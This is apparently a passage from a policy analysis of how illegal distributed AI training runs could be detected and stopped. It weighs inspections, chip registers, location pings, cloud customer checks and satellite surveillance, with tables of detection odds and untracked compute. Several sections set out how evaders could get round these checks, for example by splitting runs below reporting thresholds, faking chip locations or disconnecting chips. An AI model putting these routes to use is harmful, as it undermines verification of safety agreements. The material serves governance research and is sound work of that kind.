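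A simple calculation shows what is at stake. If each site has an independent chance *p* of exposure in a year, the chance that at least one of *n* sites is exposed is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of ten sites has an assumed 5% chance of being discovered, the chance that at least one is discovered is 40%. With a hundred sites at the same risk, at least one would almost certainly be discovered. But if each of the hundred had only a 0.5% chance, because it was smaller and had fewer staff, the total would be 39%. Splitting a run therefore helps the hider only if the risk at each site falls faster than the number of sites rises. Nobody has good figures for the risk at either the larger or the smaller sites.

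A two-year training run gives people more time to reveal it than a 100-day run does, so Rahman expects evaders to be tempted to use more chips and finish sooner. But more chips require more sites and more spending, which also attract attention.

### Inspections

Under a challenge inspection, inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice. Rahman cites as a precedent the arrangement under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year. At that rate, visiting 10,000 small data centres once each would take more than 500 years, so inspectors would need good leads about which ones to visit.

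Distributed training helps inspectors in one way. Every node has to exchange updates with the others, so evidence at one could expose the rest of the network. However, the newer asynchronous methods let training continue when a site drops out. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting all suspected sites at once, since visiting them one at a time would warn the others without stopping the run.

It is also important that audits are unannounced. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises an American bill for mentioning only "periodic" audits, because a company that knows when the auditors are coming can move its chips beforehand. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection is sensible.

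### Chip registers and location checks

Tracking chips from the factory avoids having to recognise the buildings that house them. A register would record who owns each chip and where it is, and owners would have to report every sale. MIRI recommends focusing on chips rather than data centres, partly because many data centres don't train AI and partly because only a few companies make the chips.

A register depends on accurate information about where chips go after sale. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described a comparison of five kinds of location check. He and his colleagues required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed signals (pings) met all four conditions. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every one of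 more than 10 million simulated scenarios.

A ping works because no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Light in fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about

10 × 200 / 2 = 1,000 kilometres

away along the cable. (A strict limit would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which gives 1,500 kilometres.) Replies to several servers narrow down the area. A slow reply proves little, since the network might simply be busy. The method can usually tell one region from another, but it can't identify a building.

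*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finds that software to verify a chip's location would be feasible and fairly cheap. But an attacker who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location, and MIRI warns that such extraction is possible with current chips. Feldgoise also says that location pings have serious limitations, and expects them to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs rather than stop smuggling altogether.

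Congress is considering whether to require such checks. Under the version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026, the government would have a year after the bill became law to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. Rehman points out that under the bill the government could choose either pings or on-site audits. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate had included the Act in its version of the annual defence bill by November, but the two chambers still had to agree on a final text. NVIDIA has said it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

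These measures are meant to catch smuggling, so they could show that a chip has left the country where it should be, but not that it is training a forbidden model. Rahman is more optimistic and argues that if nearly all chips reported their locations, authorities could find the nodes of a distributed run, and that it would be a warning sign if a large group of chips stopped reporting. Reporting on that scale would take years, because many existing chips can't be upgraded to report their locations.

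### Splitting a run among cloud companies

A developer that rents its chips can avoid attention by dividing the work among several cloud companies, which is a form of compute structuring. If a government requires companies to report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, a customer could buy a tenth of that from each of ten companies, and none of them would see a job large enough to report. Low-communication methods make this much more practical.

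Kryś and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Egan and Heim on how cloud companies might notice forbidden training. Each company can see how much data a customer's machines send and which outside addresses they contact. A company could rarely prove anything from its own records, but several companies could compare theirs and find that their customers' machines were communicating with each other.

Governments could also require cloud companies to verify who their customers are, as banks already must. These checks could show that ten accounts with different names had the same owner or source of money, and a regulator could then add up the compute each owner had bought. Customers who used front companies would be harder to link, so the checks would have to cover more than the name on the account.

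Neither system exists on the necessary scale. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was too slow to deal with the risk, and that developers could probably disguise their communication patterns. Cloud companies may also be reluctant to share customer information with competitors, so a government would probably have to collect it.

Customer checks have no force inside a haven, but they matter if the haven rents chips abroad. The Standard describes another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the US Commerce Department regulate Chinese companies' use of NVIDIA chips in foreign data centres. Similar rules under an international agreement could stop a haven from adding rented chips to its own.

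### How Rahman rates the countermeasures

Rahman rates six measures on how well they would work if governments adopted them, and on how much they would burden everybody else.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet bandwidth | high | low | extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | very low | very low | medium |
| Chip register with location checks | high | medium | low |
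| Whistleblower programmes | high | low | very low |
| Memory threshold for registering clusters | medium | medium | low |
| Challenge inspections | medium | medium | low |

Rahman recommends the last four. The ratings are judgements, and the paper gives no method for scoring them. This is common in the field. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise ranks 28 ways to check on AI research by informally assessing their costs and benefits.

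Some of the ratings look too high for particular cases. The "high" rating for whistleblowing may be right against a private network of thousands of nodes, but not against a network of two. The "medium" rating for inspections of states presumably applies only if the state has agreed to them.

### If a haven refuses inspectors

Rahman doesn't rate the measures separately for a haven that refuses all cooperation, so what follows is inference, based mainly on whose help each measure needs.

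Challenge inspections, the memory threshold and access to electricity records would stop working inside the haven, because they all depend on its government. Aircraft could take better pictures than satellites, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that a government can close its airspace.

Satellite surveillance would still work, since it doesn't require anyone's permission. It would probably find sites of tens of megawatts and miss most sites below ten megawatts, as it would anywhere else. A government that wanted to conceal training would have to either accept the inefficiency of many small sites or put more effort into hiding a few large ones.

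A whistleblower programme could offer money and asylum to people who left the haven, but staff inside would risk prison or worse, and their families might too. Rahman's estimate of "low" seems right. Spies and intercepted messages might reveal more, but public information isn't enough to judge how much.

Registers in the countries that make and own chips would also survive, and could show how many chips had legally reached the haven before it broke the agreement. For smuggled chips, they could at least show how many had gone missing elsewhere. Location checks would help less, because the haven could disconnect its chips from outside servers. Other countries would then know that it had something to hide, but not where the chips were.

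A haven could probably hide the location of many small sites but would find it harder to hide that it owned a very large number of chips. If an agreement allowed the haven to own chips but not to train with them, evidence that it owned many would only be grounds for suspicion.

### A few visible owners, or a growing gap?

In 2025 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told the publication Transformer that fears about distributed training were overstated. They said that only about a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a frontier model, even if they spread the work over many sites. A government can monitor that few companies by tracking their chip purchases, however many sites they use. Cloud companies know who rents large amounts of compute, and could share that information to stop a customer from dividing a run among them. Anyone else would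 have to spend a huge sum in secret while chips and suitable sites are scarce.

Later evidence supports much of this. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, and the sites in a state's frontier-scale run would be visible unless the state split them into much smaller ones. But the Transformer article's argument that a secret network of small sites would need conspicuous amounts of new fibre now looks weak, because a network using DiLoCo wouldn't. The article also warns that reinforcement learning could remove the need for both large sites and new fibre.

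Rahman argues that the enforcement gap already exists and is growing. Small nodes fall below every proposed threshold, ordinary internet connections are fast enough to link them, and the methods keep improving. Rahman originally assumed in the simulator that developers could compress their updates 16-fold without much harm, but Covenant-72B achieved 146-fold compression.

Better algorithms and more efficient chips could make forbidden training harder to detect even if distributed training stopped improving. At recent rates of progress in algorithms and in computing per watt, the power needed for a given level of capability falls almost fivefold a year. A model that needs 100 megawatts today would need about 4 megawatts in two years, and satellites might miss the training even if it all took place at one site. An agreement that slowed research would delay this. At the rates Rahman assumes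 under such an agreement, the fall from 100 to 10 megawatts would take about five years.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different sizes of site in mind. Heim and Pilz discuss frontier training in data centres that are too big to keep secret, while Rahman's nodes have at most the computing power of 16 H100s and would fit in an ordinary building. Both are probably right about the sites they describe. The evidence is poorest for sites of one to ten megawatts, which are large enough to train serious models and small enough for satellites to miss.

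Rahman also differs from Heim and Pilz on how many people a hidden run needs. Heim and Pilz's argument depends on the few large owners, who can't easily build in secret. Rahman's evader needs more workers as the run grows, so the largest hidden runs are the least plausible, which partly supports Heim and Pilz. Below about 10²⁵ FLOP, the evader needs only a few dozen nodes, and the difficulty of hiding a large workforce is much less of a safeguard.

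The share of chips that regulators can track may matter most. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold, Epoch AI has linked about 78% to the companies that own them but has located the sites of only 15%, though it was looking only for large sites. They think further work would still leave about a million unaccounted for, four times as many as a 100-day training run the size of Grok 4's would need.

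The table shows what the untracked chips could do in 100 days if one party held all of them. It assumes 16 million H100-equivalents in operation and Covenant-72B's efficiency, with no penalty for distribution.

| Share of chips tracked | H100-equivalents left over | Largest 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 99% | 160,000 | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 99.9% | 16,000 | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
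| 99.99% | 1,600 | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

No single party is likely to have all the untracked chips, so these are upper limits for a run of that length. Before low-communication training, the real limit was much lower because chips in scattered groups couldn't work on the same model. Tracking 99% of chips would be enough to prevent a hidden 100-day run on the scale of Grok 4. Enforcing MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP through a register alone would require tracking more than 99.99%. Current knowledge is far less complete. Epoch AI's 90% range for chips smuggled to China runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a gap of about 8% of all the AI compute in operation.
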